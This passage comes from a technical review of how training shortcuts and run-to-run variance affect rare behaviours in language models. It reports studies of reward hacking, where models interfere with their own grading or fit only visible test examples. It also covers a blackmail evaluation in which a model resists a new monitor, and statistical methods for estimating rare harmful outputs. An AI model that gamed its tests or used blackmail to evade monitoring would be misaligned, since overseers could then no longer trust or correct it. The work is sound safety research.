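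Nearly every setting also had just one run. The exception was a model with 4 billion parameters, trained twice on medical questions with half the criteria dropped. By the stronger judge, those two runs averaged 26.2% and 23.1%, compared with 23.2% for the run without dropping. The two runs therefore differed by about as much as the reported three-point gain. The gain on science was larger, at seven points, but nobody has repeated it. The method also saves no computation, since the judge scores every criterion anyway.

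### SimHack: when an exploit takes over

*SimHack* (Deng, Bie and Ponomareva, October 2026) reports on 325 training runs covering 33 recipes and over 19 million rollouts. The runs used GRPO to train Qwen3 models with 0.6 billion and 4 billion parameters on programming problems. The researchers deliberately left flaws in the grading so that a model could earn the full reward by interfering with its own evaluation or by satisfying only the examples it could see. Automatic checks labelled each rollout as correct, hacking or other.

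They define the *onset* of reward hacking as the first training step at which at least half of the sampled rollouts hack. If a run never reaches that threshold, they set its onset to the last step.

The initial hacking rate did not determine the onset. One model hacked more often than another before training but took much longer to reach the halfway point. In the problems with visible examples, programs written only to fit the examples eventually dominated, even though they were much rarer at the start than wrong programs that happened to pass the examples, which were fairly common. In *Countdown-Code* (2026), Qwen3-8B hacked in 3% of cases on a separate programming benchmark after supervised fine-tuning, and in 17% after reinforcement learning in an environment with a flawed test.

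Other training choices mattered even when the starting model was the same. Onset could come earlier with more rollouts per prompt, which Deng and colleagues explain by the greater chance of finding a rare exploit. Using fewer rollouts could therefore delay an unwanted behaviour, but it would delay a rare good solution for the same reason. However, Deng and colleagues count onset in steps, and a step with 64 rollouts per prompt generates four times as many rollouts as one with 16, so an earlier onset in steps may not be earlier in total rollouts.

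The order of the prompts also had a large effect, because each update changes the model that attempts the next problems. Starting with easy problems led to earlier hacking than many other orders. Deng and colleagues suggest that this leaves until late in training the hard problems, for which correct solutions are scarce and compete less with the exploit. They also picked four orders that their simulator predicted would delay hacking. In real training, hacking began 96.6% later on average with these than with four ordinary orders. Accuracy before hacking began, counting only honest solutions, was 4.7% higher in relative terms.

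### Predicting the onset

Deng and colleagues ran eight recipes for the larger model ten times each. To measure the variation, they repeatedly split each recipe's runs at random into two sets of five and compared the median onsets. The medians differed by 23.5% on average, and by 44.5% for a recipe that put the prompts most prone to hacking last, so even five full runs only roughly predicted the median onset of another five. For a recipe with less than half the usual learning rate, the two medians were always identical, probably because most runs ended before onset.

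Their simulator, also called SimHack, tries to predict the onset without training the larger model. It works in a loop:

1. For each prompt, it stores the probabilities of a correct, hacking or other rollout. The starting values come from rollouts of the untrained model.
2. It takes the prompts that the recipe schedules for the next step and draws a random outcome for each rollout.
3. It scores these outcomes against others for the same prompt, as GRPO does, and updates the probabilities for every prompt, including those outside the batch.
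4. It returns to step 2 with the new probabilities, and continues until the end of the planned run.

The update acts on log-odds. Leaving out a smoothing term, it is

Δ ← (1 + ηA) Δ + ηb,

where Δ is the change in a behaviour's log-odds since the start and η scales with the learning rate. A and b depend on the outcomes just drawn. A strengthens or weakens the changes that have already happened, and b adds new ones. Through b, a hack on one prompt can make hacking more likely on another.

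The researchers fitted these effects to ten runs of the smaller model, all using one recipe. They then simulated each of the larger model's eight recipes 100 times. For each recipe, the table compares how well the simulator and a forecast based on five real runs predict five other real runs.

| | Simulator | Five real runs |
|---|---|---|
| Error in the median onset | 11.3% | 23.5% |
| Error score for early onsets (lower is better) | 0.079 | 0.083 |
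| Rank correlation across recipes (1 is a perfect ranking) | 0.85 | 0.67 |

The simulator can predict more accurately than five real runs because five runs are a small sample, whereas 100 simulations average out most of the noise. Its 11.3% error is probably about as low as this test can show. If the test used means instead of medians, the two sets of five would lie equally far from the ten-run mean, on opposite sides. A forecast exactly equal to the ten-run mean would then have half the error of the five real runs, or about 12%.

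The second row of the table is about the step by which a fifth of the runs have reached onset. The simulator was only slightly better than the real runs on average, and it was worse on three of the eight recipes. It predicts a typical run better than an unusually early one, and a developer who trains only one model needs to know about both.

With the prompt order fixed, the random outcomes in step 2 are the only source of chance in the simulator. They produce a spread of onsets broadly similar to the spread in the real runs, which suggests that sampling accounts for much of the variation. But the exploit received full reward, so the incentive did not depend on chance, and an exact gradient would have reinforced the exploit too. The runs also used AdamW and gradient clipping, so they do not test an unbiased estimate on its own.

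### Repeated hacks within a session

In *Hack-Verifiable Environments*, Roth, Samanta and colleagues (2026) found a setting in which rare events are not independent, although calculations about them usually assume they are. Three models each played 20 sessions of ten word games in a row. The models could remember earlier games in the session and could cheat by finding the answer instead of working it out. A model often played several games before it first cheated, but after that it almost always cheated again.

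This effect comes from memory within a session. The models' parameters stayed fixed, so the experiment does not show that training on one hack leads to more. The effect could still matter when training on long episodes with several tasks. Suppose a run contains ten hacks and a shortcut keeps a random tenth of the episodes. The chance of losing all ten hacks is 35% if they occur in separate episodes, but 90% if they all occur in one.

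### How much repeated runs differ

*Why2Speak* (Mendi and Bent, August 2026) compared two reward objectives for training Qwen3-8B to decide whether an assistant should speak up in a group conversation or stay silent. One objective rewarded only correct decisions. The other added a bonus when a decision depended on the model's written reasoning. Mendi and Bent trained three models with each objective.

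To measure this dependence, they either replaced all of the reasoning with meaningless filler or cut its second half. The table gives the share of decisions that changed with the filler minus the share that changed with the cut. A positive value means that the content of the reasoning influenced the decisions.

| Reward | Run 1 | Run 2 | Run 3 | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Correct decisions | +0.046 | −0.070 | +0.110 | +0.029 |
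| Correct decisions plus bonus | +0.080 | +0.110 | +0.063 | +0.084 |

The averages differ by 0.056, but the three runs with the simpler reward span 0.18, and one has the opposite sign. Mendi and Bent tested each of the six results on individual decisions, and all six were statistically significant. A researcher with only one run could therefore have reported a clear effect in either direction. Testing individual decisions shows how a particular model behaves, but not that the reward caused the behaviour. For this reason, Mendi and Bent treat each training run, rather than each test item, as the unit of evidence.

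*Thinking in a Low-Resource Language* (2026) describes several training runs that used the same recipe with different random seeds. The seeds changed only the starting values of some added parameters and the order of the data. The variance between the trained models was about twice the sampling variance that error bars usually reflect.

A model's average score can be stable across training runs even when its failure rates are not. In *Correctness vs Efficiency* (2026), a 32-billion-parameter model solved about 62% of programming problems after training, with a standard deviation of at most half a percentage point across three seeds. The rate of failures from exceeding resource limits varied more, with standard deviations of 1.3 and 3.3 points in the two conditions compared. The rate also differed greatly between the conditions, at 17.3% and 49.0%, although accuracy was nearly the same whichever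 tests the training used.

### Variation without sampling noise

Runs also differ for reasons other than noise in the gradient estimate. In *Wrong the Same Way*, Li, Pandey and Chen (2026) trained a tiny transformer, with about 100,000 parameters, to multiply single digits. Each of the 64 problems had only 100 possible answers, so they could compute the exact gradient instead of estimating it from rollouts. The grader accepted the correct answer and one wrong answer to each problem.

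In one condition, the same wrong answer worked for all 64 problems. Li and colleagues measured the probability that a rewarded answer was wrong, averaged over the problems. It started at about 13%, and across ten runs with exact gradients it ended between 2% and 56%, with a median of 11%. The seeds set the starting parameters and the choice of wrong answers. These differences were enough to produce this spread without any error in the gradient.

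Li and colleagues also trained with GRPO, sampling groups of eight rollouts. The share of wrong answers then rose by 66 percentage points on average, compared with 3 points for exact gradients. This comparison does not isolate the effect of sampling, because the GRPO runs also divided by the standard deviation and they selected the learning rate separately for each method. At three times the learning rate, the share rose by 60 points in the runs with exact gradients.

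When each problem had its own wrong answer, the share of wrong answers fell to 2.5% on average with exact gradients. The share fell because all problems use the same model parameters. Training on a problem that accepts a given wrong answer makes that answer more likely on other problems, and training on a problem that rejects it makes it less likely. Li and colleagues confirmed this by giving each problem its own copy of the transformer, after which it no longer mattered how many problems accepted the same wrong answer.

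An exploit that works on only a few tasks can therefore disappear during training even if the grader always rewards it on those tasks. Whether it does depends on the learning rate. At the three lowest learning rates, all ten runs suppressed the wrong answers that worked for only one problem, while at the two highest, all ten amplified them. The model is far smaller than any useful language model, and Li and colleagues planted the exploits in advance.

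### OpenAI's goblins

Parameter sharing can also spread a habit to settings where nothing rewards it. OpenAI's *Where the goblins came from* (April 2026) traces an example in which the company's models, starting with GPT-5.1, increasingly used goblins, gremlins and other creatures in metaphors. After GPT-5.1 launched, use of the word "goblin" in ChatGPT rose by 175%. No evaluation score or training metric revealed the change. OpenAI first investigated after users complained that the model was overfamiliar and a safety researcher noticed the creatures.

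The habit was concentrated in "Nerdy", an optional personality with instructions to be playful. Nerdy accounted for 2.5% of ChatGPT's responses but 66.7% of the goblin mentions. Its responses averaged about 78 times as many goblin mentions as other ChatGPT responses.

OpenAI compared answers to the same training tasks with and without the words "goblin" or "gremlin". In 76.2% of the datasets, the reward meant to encourage the Nerdy style gave higher scores to the answers with those words. This difference in reward explains the spread of the words much better than sampling noise does. Sampling noise might reinforce a word in one batch, but it would not make the reward score that word higher across most datasets. With this reward, even an exact gradient would have made the words more common.

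Training applied this reward only when the prompt asked for the Nerdy personality. But as creature mentions increased with that prompt, they increased by nearly the same proportion without it. OpenAI concludes that the habit transferred from one setting to the other. *Data-Centric Interpretability for LLM-based Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (2026) describes a similar case in game-playing agents. The agents received a small reward for each message and learned to send duplicates. They also began to write duplicate diary entries, which were not rewarded.

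Goblins also spread through the training data. Developers often use a model's own rollouts as examples for supervised fine-tuning, in which a model learns to reproduce given answers. Once the reward had made goblins more common, some of these examples mentioned them. A model trained on the examples then became more likely to mention goblins, even without a reward. OpenAI found many such examples in the fine-tuning data for GPT-5.5. It also found mentions of raccoons, trolls, ogres and pigeons, though most uses of "frog" were legitimate.

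This loop can carry a habit from one model to the next after its original cause has gone. OpenAI retired the Nerdy personality in March, and mentions of goblins in GPT-5.4 dropped. GPT-5.5 never offered that personality, but it mentioned goblins more often than GPT-5.4 did without it. GPT-5.5's training had begun before OpenAI found the cause. OpenAI later removed the reward, filtered creature words from the training data, and added an instruction against the habit for GPT-5.5 in its coding tool. OpenAI did not measure how much of the spread came from each route. The goblin mentions were harmless, but the same process could spread a dangerous habit.

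### MiniMax's forgotten tokens

A rare ability can also vanish when no reward is involved. In 2026, users noticed that MiniMax's M2 models could not write the name of Ma Jiaqi, a Chinese singer, though they could still answer questions about him. The models had a single token for the two characters of his given name, and they no longer produced it.

The base model could complete the name correctly before MiniMax trained it to hold conversations. The later training data contained fewer than five examples with that token. The main damage occurred during supervised fine-tuning, so sampling rollouts did not cause it.

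MiniMax compared the model's weights before and after fine-tuning. The input weights, which represent a token when the model reads it, had hardly changed. The output weights, which help determine how likely the model is to write the token, had changed a lot. The output weights for the singer's name were originally closest to those for other names, but after fine-tuning their nearest neighbours included markers for tool calls and fragments of code. This explains how the model could recognise the name without being able to write it.

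The drift resembles how an answer loses probability when it is missing from a group of rollouts. At each position, supervised training raises the score of the correct token and lowers the scores of all the others, so nearly every update to a token that is almost never correct is a small decrease. MiniMax did not test this explanation separately, and changes elsewhere in the model may have contributed.

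The problem affected many tokens besides the one name. MiniMax measured how much the direction of each token's output weights had changed using *cosine similarity*, which is 1 if the direction is unchanged. The average over about 200,000 tokens was 0.984, close to no change, but the lowest value was 0.329. Japanese tokens made up more than 40% of those that changed most. This also suggested a cause for an older fault, in which the model mixed foreign words into Japanese answers.

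MiniMax's repair was to add about 500 conversations to the usual fine-tuning data and train the model again. For these conversations, MiniMax divided the vocabulary into lists of about 8,000 tokens, shuffled each list and asked the model to repeat it. This ensured that every token appeared as the correct output at least 20 times.

| Answers containing characters from the wrong language | Before | After |
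|---|---|---|
| Japanese question about New Year's gifts: Russian characters | 47% | 1% |
| Japanese question about a shrine on Mount Fuji: Russian characters | 5% | 1% |
| Korean request for a short story: Chinese characters | 49% | 38% |

Each figure comes from 100 answers to a single prompt, so the fall from 47% to 1% does not describe Japanese answers in general. The Korean result is less clear than it looks in the table, because MiniMax's text gives a different earlier rate, 30%. The company suspects that mixed Korean and Chinese examples in the training data caused the Korean fault, which extra coverage would not fix. In 16 separate tests, mostly on forgotten words, the repaired model passed 13 and the original passed 4. The lowest cosine similarity rose to 0.971.

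A developer could recreate the original gap with an unbiased shortcut, such as training on a random tenth of the examples and giving each a weight of 10. The expected gradient at the start would be unchanged, but in 66% of runs the sample would contain no examples of a token that has four in the full data. With MiniMax's minimum of 20 examples, this would happen in 12% of runs. The developer could bring that below 1% by requiring at least 44 examples of the token in the full data, or by enforcing the minimum after choosing the tenth.

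## Stronger guarantees and how to test for them

MiniMax's repair gave every token a minimum number of appearances, which an unbiased estimate does not guarantee. Developers could require efficiency methods to do the same. They could also accept a weaker guarantee, such as a limit on the weights, or require stronger ones about the accuracy of the estimate or the behaviour of the trained model.

### A limit on the second moment

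The mildest addition to unbiasedness is an upper limit on M, the average squared importance weight. If the quantity being averaged never exceeds F in size, the variance of an average over N rollouts is at most F²M/N. Cantelli's inequality turns this into a confidence limit. With probability at least 1 − δ, the true average is at least

estimate − F √((1 − δ)M/(δN)).

*Policy Optimization via Importance Sampling* (2018) uses a bound of this type because importance weights can have tails too heavy for sharper inequalities. The bound is loose. For example, if rewards are between 0 and 1, M = 4 and there are 1,000 rollouts, an estimate of 0.5 guarantees only that the true average is above 0.22, at 95% confidence.

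A weight cap limits M but adds bias. Mixing in fresh rollouts avoids the bias. If a share α of the rollouts comes from the current model and the rest from the old one, each rollout can have the weight

p/(αp + (1 − α)μ),

where p and μ are its probabilities under the current and old models. This weight is never above 1/α, so with a tenth of the rollouts fresh, M is at most 10. For a rare behaviour, the estimate is never noticeably less precise than one from the fresh rollouts alone. The developer has to generate those rollouts and compute the probability of every rollout under both models.

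A small M still provides little information about a rare behaviour. In the earlier example, a behaviour grew from one in 100,000 rollouts to one in 10,000. M was 1.0008, yet 37% of samples contained no instance of it.

### A minimum expected count

A developer can instead require a minimum number of examples. If a behaviour occurs at rate q, and a rollout that shows it has a chance r of entering an update, then n rollouts should satisfy

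n q r ≥ m.

For independent occurrences, the chance that training misses the behaviour entirely is then at most e^(−m). If all the examples have equal weight, the standard deviation of their weighted total is at most 1/√m of the correct total. At m = 4.6, the chance of a complete miss is at most 1%, but the standard deviation can still be 47% of the correct total.

For a behaviour that occurs once in 100,000 rollouts, reaching m = 4.6 requires 460,000 rollouts if the run trains on all of them and 4.6 million if it keeps a tenth. No practical batch is that large, so the requirement has to apply over many updates, during which the rate may change. The formula also assumes that occurrences are independent, so it understates the risk when they cluster in a few episodes.

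### Over-sampling rare categories

If a developer knows where a behaviour is likely to occur, they can observe more instances of it without running more rollouts. Suppose 1% of prompts let an agent delete files, and the agent deletes the wrong ones in one of every 1,000 rollouts on those prompts. The overall rate is one in 100,000. The developer can run 20,000 rollouts and uses half of them on the file-deletion prompts. Those prompts make up 1% of the original mix and 50% of the sample, so their rollouts get a weight of 0.02. The others get a weight of 1.98.

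| | Uniform sampling | Half from the category | Half from the category, but the behaviour occurs only elsewhere |
|---|---|---|---|
| Expected occurrences | 0.2 | 10 | 0.1 |
| Expected weighted count | 0.2 | 0.2 | 0.2 |
| Chance of no occurrence | 82% | 0.005% | 90% |
| Standard deviation, relative to the correct value | 224% | 32% | 315% |

Over-sampling replaces a few heavily weighted examples with many lightly weighted ones, so gradient clipping and Adam are less likely to shrink the examples' contribution. A developer who mainly wants to eliminate the behaviour could deliberately introduce bias by leaving out the weights, which would make each deletion count 50 times as much. The last column shows how much worse the results are when the developer chooses the wrong category.

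In *Weighted Ensemble Sampling for Rare-Event Estimation in Language Models*, Liu, Didier and colleagues (2026) apply the same idea within responses. Their method pauses generation at intervals and sorts the unfinished responses into bins. It then copies responses in bins that have few and drops some from bins that have many, while preserving each bin's total weight. They prove that the resulting estimate of an event's probability is unbiased however the bins are chosen.

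One test of the method used toxic stories that a small model wrote about once in 80,000 attempts. Every version tested was unbiased, but they differed in how often they estimated the rate as zero from 14,336 samples. Random bins did so in 91% of runs, whereas plain sampling would do so in about 84%. The best version did so in only 3%, using bins based on the model's internal activations early in the response and on a toxicity score later.

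### High-probability bounds

A stronger requirement is that the estimate be close to the truth in nearly every run. For n independent samples between 0 and b, with variance σ², Bernstein's inequality limits the chance that their average is off by t or more to

2 exp(−nt²/(2σ² + 2bt/3)).

With Bernstein's inequality, estimating a rate of one in 1,000 to within half its value, with 95% confidence, requires about 34,400 rollouts. Hoeffding's inequality requires 7.4 million because it uses only the range b, whereas Bernstein's also uses the variance σ², which is small for a rare event. If a shortcut keeps a tenth of the rollouts and gives them a weight of 10, both σ² and b grow about tenfold, and the run must generate 344,000 rollouts.

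In practice, nobody knows the variance. Thomas, Theocharous and Ghavamzadeh (2015), in *High Confidence Off-Policy Evaluation*, start from a version that uses the sample variance V. With probability at least 1 − δ, the true average is at least

sample average − √(2V ln(2/δ)/n) − 7b ln(2/δ)/(3(n − 1)).

"High Confidence Off-Policy Evaluation" uses data from an old policy to calculate a lower limit on a new policy's expected reward that holds with high probability. In one test, an underpowered car has to climb a hill, and 100,000 episodes from the old policy gave an average weighted reward of 0.191. The largest weighted reward in the data was about 316, but the largest possible one was over a billion. Standard inequalities use the largest possible value, so their lower limits were far below zero, even though the expected reward cannot be negative. Maurer and Pontil's empirical Bernstein inequality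 gave −129,703, and Hoeffding's inequality gave −5,831,000.

Their solution is to cap the weighted rewards. Rewards are never negative, so a cap can only lower their average, and a lower limit for the capped average also holds for the true average. With a cap of around 100, chosen on a separate twentieth of the data, the lower limit was 0.154.

For a harmful behaviour, however, a developer needs an *upper* limit, and a cap can remove the evidence of harm. *Safe Exploration for Optimizing Contextual Bandits* (2020) computes upper limits from the same inequality, but without a cap they still depend on b. A developer can avoid this by applying the capped method to the share of *harmless* rollouts and subtracting the result from 1. This is valid but imprecise. Even if the weights have a variance of only 0.01 and none of 100,000 rollouts is harmful, the upper limit on the harm rate is about one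 in 1,000. With the same number of fresh, unweighted rollouts, it would be about one in 33,000.

Weighted importance sampling, also called self-normalised weighting, avoids the dependence on b because its estimate always stays within the range of the rewards. Kuzborskij, Vernade and colleagues (2020), in *Confident Off-Policy Evaluation and Selection through Self-Normalized Importance Weighting*, prove that, with probability at least 1 − 2e^(−x), the true value is at least

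B × (estimate − ε) − √(x/(2n)).

Here ε grows with the scatter of the weights. B accounts for the estimator's bias and falls from about 1 towards 0 as the two policies diverge. The theorem covers single decisions with one correct action each. At 95% confidence with 100,000 samples, the last term alone is 0.004, which is four times a rate of one in 1,000.

Approximate limits need less data than strict bounds. *Bootstrapping with Models* (2016) cites earlier work in which resampling the data made estimates ten times more data-efficient than strict bounds did. But if the data contain no example of a behaviour, no resample will contain one either, and the method gives a rate of exactly zero.

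### Averaging only the worst outcomes

Training or testing can also measure *conditional value at risk*, the average over the worst share α of outcomes. If a destructive action causes a loss of 100 units and occurs once in 100,000 rollouts, the average loss over all rollouts is 0.001. The average over the worst 1% is 0.1, so the action counts 100 times as much.

The sampling problem remains, because a batch of 10,000 rollouts still has a 90% chance of containing no such action. The measure also works only if the grader penalises the harm. An exploit that earns full marks is scored among the best outcomes, so a measure of the worst outcomes doesn't include it.

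### A guarantee about the trained model

None of these bounds on an estimate extends to the end of training. Let Q be the rate at which a trained model shows a behaviour. Q differs between runs, so a guarantee has to compare probabilities. For a tolerable rate t, it could require

P(Q > t with the shortcut) ≤ P(Q > t with full training) + δ.

*High Confidence Policy Improvement*, by Thomas, Theocharous and Ghavamzadeh, gives a similar guarantee for average reward. The user chooses a minimum performance, and the probability that the algorithm returns a policy below that minimum is at most δ. However, a rare behaviour hardly affects average performance.

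Evidence about the rate of a rare behaviour in a large neural network has to come from repeated training. If the rate stays below t in each of 59 runs with the shortcut, a developer can be 95% confident that it would exceed t in fewer than 5% of such runs. This bound applies only to the prompts used for testing.

### Behaviours nobody has named

All these methods require someone to name the behaviour first. A minimum count has to be a count of some category, and over-sampling requires knowing where the behaviour is likely to occur. The required sample grows slowly with the number of behaviours named. Covering a million behaviours at once replaces ln(2/δ) in Bernstein's inequality with ln(2,000,000/δ), which raises the required sample less than fivefold. Building a check that recognises each behaviour is harder than collecting the extra samples.

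In principle, a limit on the *total variation distance* between two models would also cover unnamed behaviours. This distance is the largest difference in the probability that the models assign to any set of responses. If it is below one in 100,000, no behaviour's rate can differ by more than that. The usual way to prove such a limit is Pinsker's inequality, under which the distance is at most √(KL/2). KL would then have to be below 0.0000000002 nats per response. Two pieces of software running the same parameters can differ by 0.0008 nats per token, so separately trained models have no realistic chance of meeting this standard.

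Saved samples can help estimate a behaviour's rate once someone names the behaviour. After running their method for one definition of toxicity, Liu and colleagues broadened the definition and reused the samples. For the broadest definition, three versions of the method that used internal activations gave estimates within about 2% of the reference rate, while two methods that had trained a special sampler for the original definition gave estimates about 60% too low. But the new definition covered milder cases of the same behaviour. For an unrelated behaviour, the estimate would still be unbiased but might be no more precise than one from plain sampling.

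### How many samples per model

Suppose one trained model shows a behaviour once in 1,000 responses and another shows it twice. With the usual 5% significance level, the number of responses needed from *each* model for an 80% chance of detecting the difference is

(1.96 + 0.84)² × (0.001 × 0.999 + 0.002 × 0.998)/0.001² ≈ 23,500.

The number of responses needed to detect a doubling in a behaviour's rate is inversely proportional to that rate, so telling one in 100,000 from two in 100,000 takes about 2.35 million responses per model.

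A test that finds no cases of a behaviour only puts an upper limit on its rate. If the true rate is q, the chance of seeing no cases in n responses is (1 − q)ⁿ, which falls to 5% when q is about 3/n. So if 3,000 responses contain no cases, the rate could still be as high as about one in 1,000, at 95% confidence.

### Why samples cannot stand in for runs

These calculations compare two particular models, not the two recipes that produced them. If a recipe's trained models differ in their rates with a standard deviation of s, the average over R runs, each tested on n responses, has a variance of about

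(s² + q(1 − q)/n)/R.

Sampling more responses from each model shrinks only the second term. Suppose q is 0.001, s is 0.0005, and we sample 23,500 responses from each of five models. The average then has a standard deviation of 0.00024, and unlimited responses would lower it only to 0.00022.

A *permutation test* treats each run as one observation and calculates how often randomly relabelling the runs would produce a difference at least as large as the observed one. With five runs per recipe, there are 252 ways to divide the ten runs into two groups of five. Even if every run with one recipe scores above every run with the other, swapping the two recipe labels gives an equally large difference, so the smallest possible two-sided p-value is 2/252, or about 0.008. With three runs per recipe, the smallest is 2/20, or 0.1, so no result can reach the usual 0.05 threshold.

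Models that learn to reward hack can also begin to misbehave in unrelated situations. In *Shallow Beliefs* (September 2026), Jose and Stastny tested whether they could prevent this by first training a model on synthetic documents that presented reward hacking as acceptable. They ran reinforcement learning four times on that model and five times on a model that had not been trained on the documents.

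The documents appeared to make the problem worse. Misalignment scores ranged from 0.37 to 0.55 with the documents and from 0.25 to 0.36 without them. The error bars in the paper's main chart pool the evaluation samples from all runs, which can understate the variation between runs, so the appendix repeats the analysis with one score per run. Of the 126 ways to choose four runs out of nine, only the actual grouping gives so large a difference, so p is 1/126, or about 0.008. A comparison with five runs whose training prompts described hacking as acceptable gives the same p-value.

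One evaluation, which tests whether a model will use blackmail to block a new monitoring system, already gave high scores after the document training alone. Excluding this evaluation, the two p-values are 0.016 and 0.024, which are still fairly strong results for so few runs. However, the four runs appear to share one document-trained starting model. If so, they show the variation from reinforcement learning but not from the document training.

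Five runs can reveal a large, consistent shift but will often miss an occasional disaster. In the earlier constant-reward example, the shortcut made a behaviour take over in 7% of runs. There is a 70% chance that this would happen in none of five runs, and it takes 42 runs to have a 95% chance of seeing it at least once.

### Estimating probabilities too small to sample

Better estimators can reduce the number of responses needed per model, though not the number of runs. In *Estimating the Probabilities of Rare Outputs in Language Models*, Wu and Hilton (2024) studied this problem, which they call *low probability estimation*, in transformers with one to four layers. They asked how often a random input would make a particular token the model's top choice. The true probabilities, between one in a billion and one in 100,000, came from about 4.3 billion samples, while each estimation method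 could use only 65,536.

One way to estimate the probability that a model outputs a rare token is *importance sampling*, which searches for inputs that produce the token and corrects for the search with importance weights. Another method, *activation extrapolation*, doesn't need to find an example. Its main version splits each of n internal activations into two uncorrelated parts, recombines them in all n² ways as if the parts were independent, and counts how many combinations would produce the token. Both methods were more accurate than plain sampling, and importance sampling was the more accurate of the two. Wu and Hilton still value extrapolation because a search fails when examples are too hard to find. They acknowledge that single tokens are unrealistic targets, since the harms that matter usually involve long outputs or actions.

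Parulekar and Liu (2026), in *Estimating Rare Events in Language Models with Proper Evaluation*, found that importance-sampling estimates often collapsed to zero for the rarest tokens, although they are unbiased in principle. Extrapolation avoided zeros but tended to overestimate, especially for the rarest tokens. A third method, which moves step by step towards activations that produce the token, was closer to the truth on average but more scattered. It generally scored better than extrapolation when errors in both directions counted about equally, but worse when underestimates were penalised much more heavily. A biased estimate can therefore be the better choice for a safety test.

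Later methods handle complete responses. *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions* (Angell, Singhal and colleagues, 2026) shows that sampling one answer per request can miss rare harms. Llama-3.1-8B gave a harmful answer to 1.6% of 313 dangerous requests when asked once, but to 74% of them at least once in 10,000 attempts. The paper's method alters the model's activations to make harmful answers more common, samples from the altered model, and reweights the answers to estimate the original model's rates. It matched plain sampling with 10 to 20 times fewer samples, and 500 samples were enough to estimate probabilities around one in 10,000. The method needs a judge that can recognise the harm.

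*Rare Event Estimation via Iterative Unalignment* (Yang, Mittal and colleagues, 2026) describes a method that retrains a copy of the model to produce the event more often while limiting how far the copy drifts from the original. The tests included events as rare as one in a billion. When the event was the appearance of certain tokens in the text, with a probability below one in ten million, the method was on average over 800 times as efficient as plain sampling, even with retraining included. With 128 samples from GPT-2, the average 95th-percentile error for these events was a factor of about 16, which is too large to detect a doubling in their probability.

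The main danger is that the altered model learns to produce the event in one way and rarely produces it in others. Most estimates are then too low, and an occasional one includes a sample with an enormous weight. The improved samplers of Li and colleagues keep the relative error under control as an event becomes rarer, but they rely on the assumption that one way of reaching the event dominates. Harmful behaviour in a language model may not meet that condition.

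In *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025) use a sample of prompts to forecast how risky the worst prompt in a larger set will be. For each prompt in the sample, they measure the probability p that it triggers a behaviour. They found that the riskiest prompt's score, −log(−log p), tends to rise linearly with the logarithm of the number of prompts, and they fit that line to the ten highest scores. For example, if the riskiest of 100 prompts has a p of 0.1% and the riskiest of 1,000 has a p of 1%, each tenfold increase in prompts divides −log p by 1.5, so the forecast for the riskiest prompt is 4.6% among 10,000 prompts and 13% among 100,000.

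Of the misuse forecasts that extrapolated from 900 samples to 90,000, 86% were within a factor of ten of the true risk. Across all settings, 34% of the forecasts of the riskiest prompt were too low. The tests covered at most a thousandfold increase in scale and assumed users would send the same kinds of prompts as in the evaluation. Such forecasts can warn that a behaviour will appear after release, but they are too coarse to show that a shortcut has doubled its rate.

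### The cost of testing

Repeating full training runs to test a shortcut can cancel the shortcut's savings. If a shortcut halves the cost of a run, five runs with it and five without cost as much as 7.5 ordinary runs. The developer recovers that expense only after 15 production runs with the shortcut. Testing for a disaster that occurs in 7% of runs is far more expensive.

Small models make it practical to repeat training runs. If a small run uses a hundredth of the compute of a full one, 42 runs of each recipe use less than one full run. Simulation takes even less compute, and SimHack's forecasts for a larger model from runs of a smaller one suggest that simulation can help screen recipes. A developer can also save the rollouts from one full run and apply the shortcut's random selection to them thousands of times. This shows how often the shortcut would miss a known behaviour or give it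 too much weight, but it doesn't account for how each update changes later rollouts.

Screening training recipes with small runs is better for rejecting them than for approving them. A shortcut that often loses a rare behaviour in small runs is a poor candidate for a large one. But a small model may be unable to find an exploit that a larger one would, so passing the screen doesn't show that the shortcut is safe at full scale. Developers can reserve the expensive repeated runs for the few recipes that pass, and for behaviours that would do serious harm even if they occurred only once.
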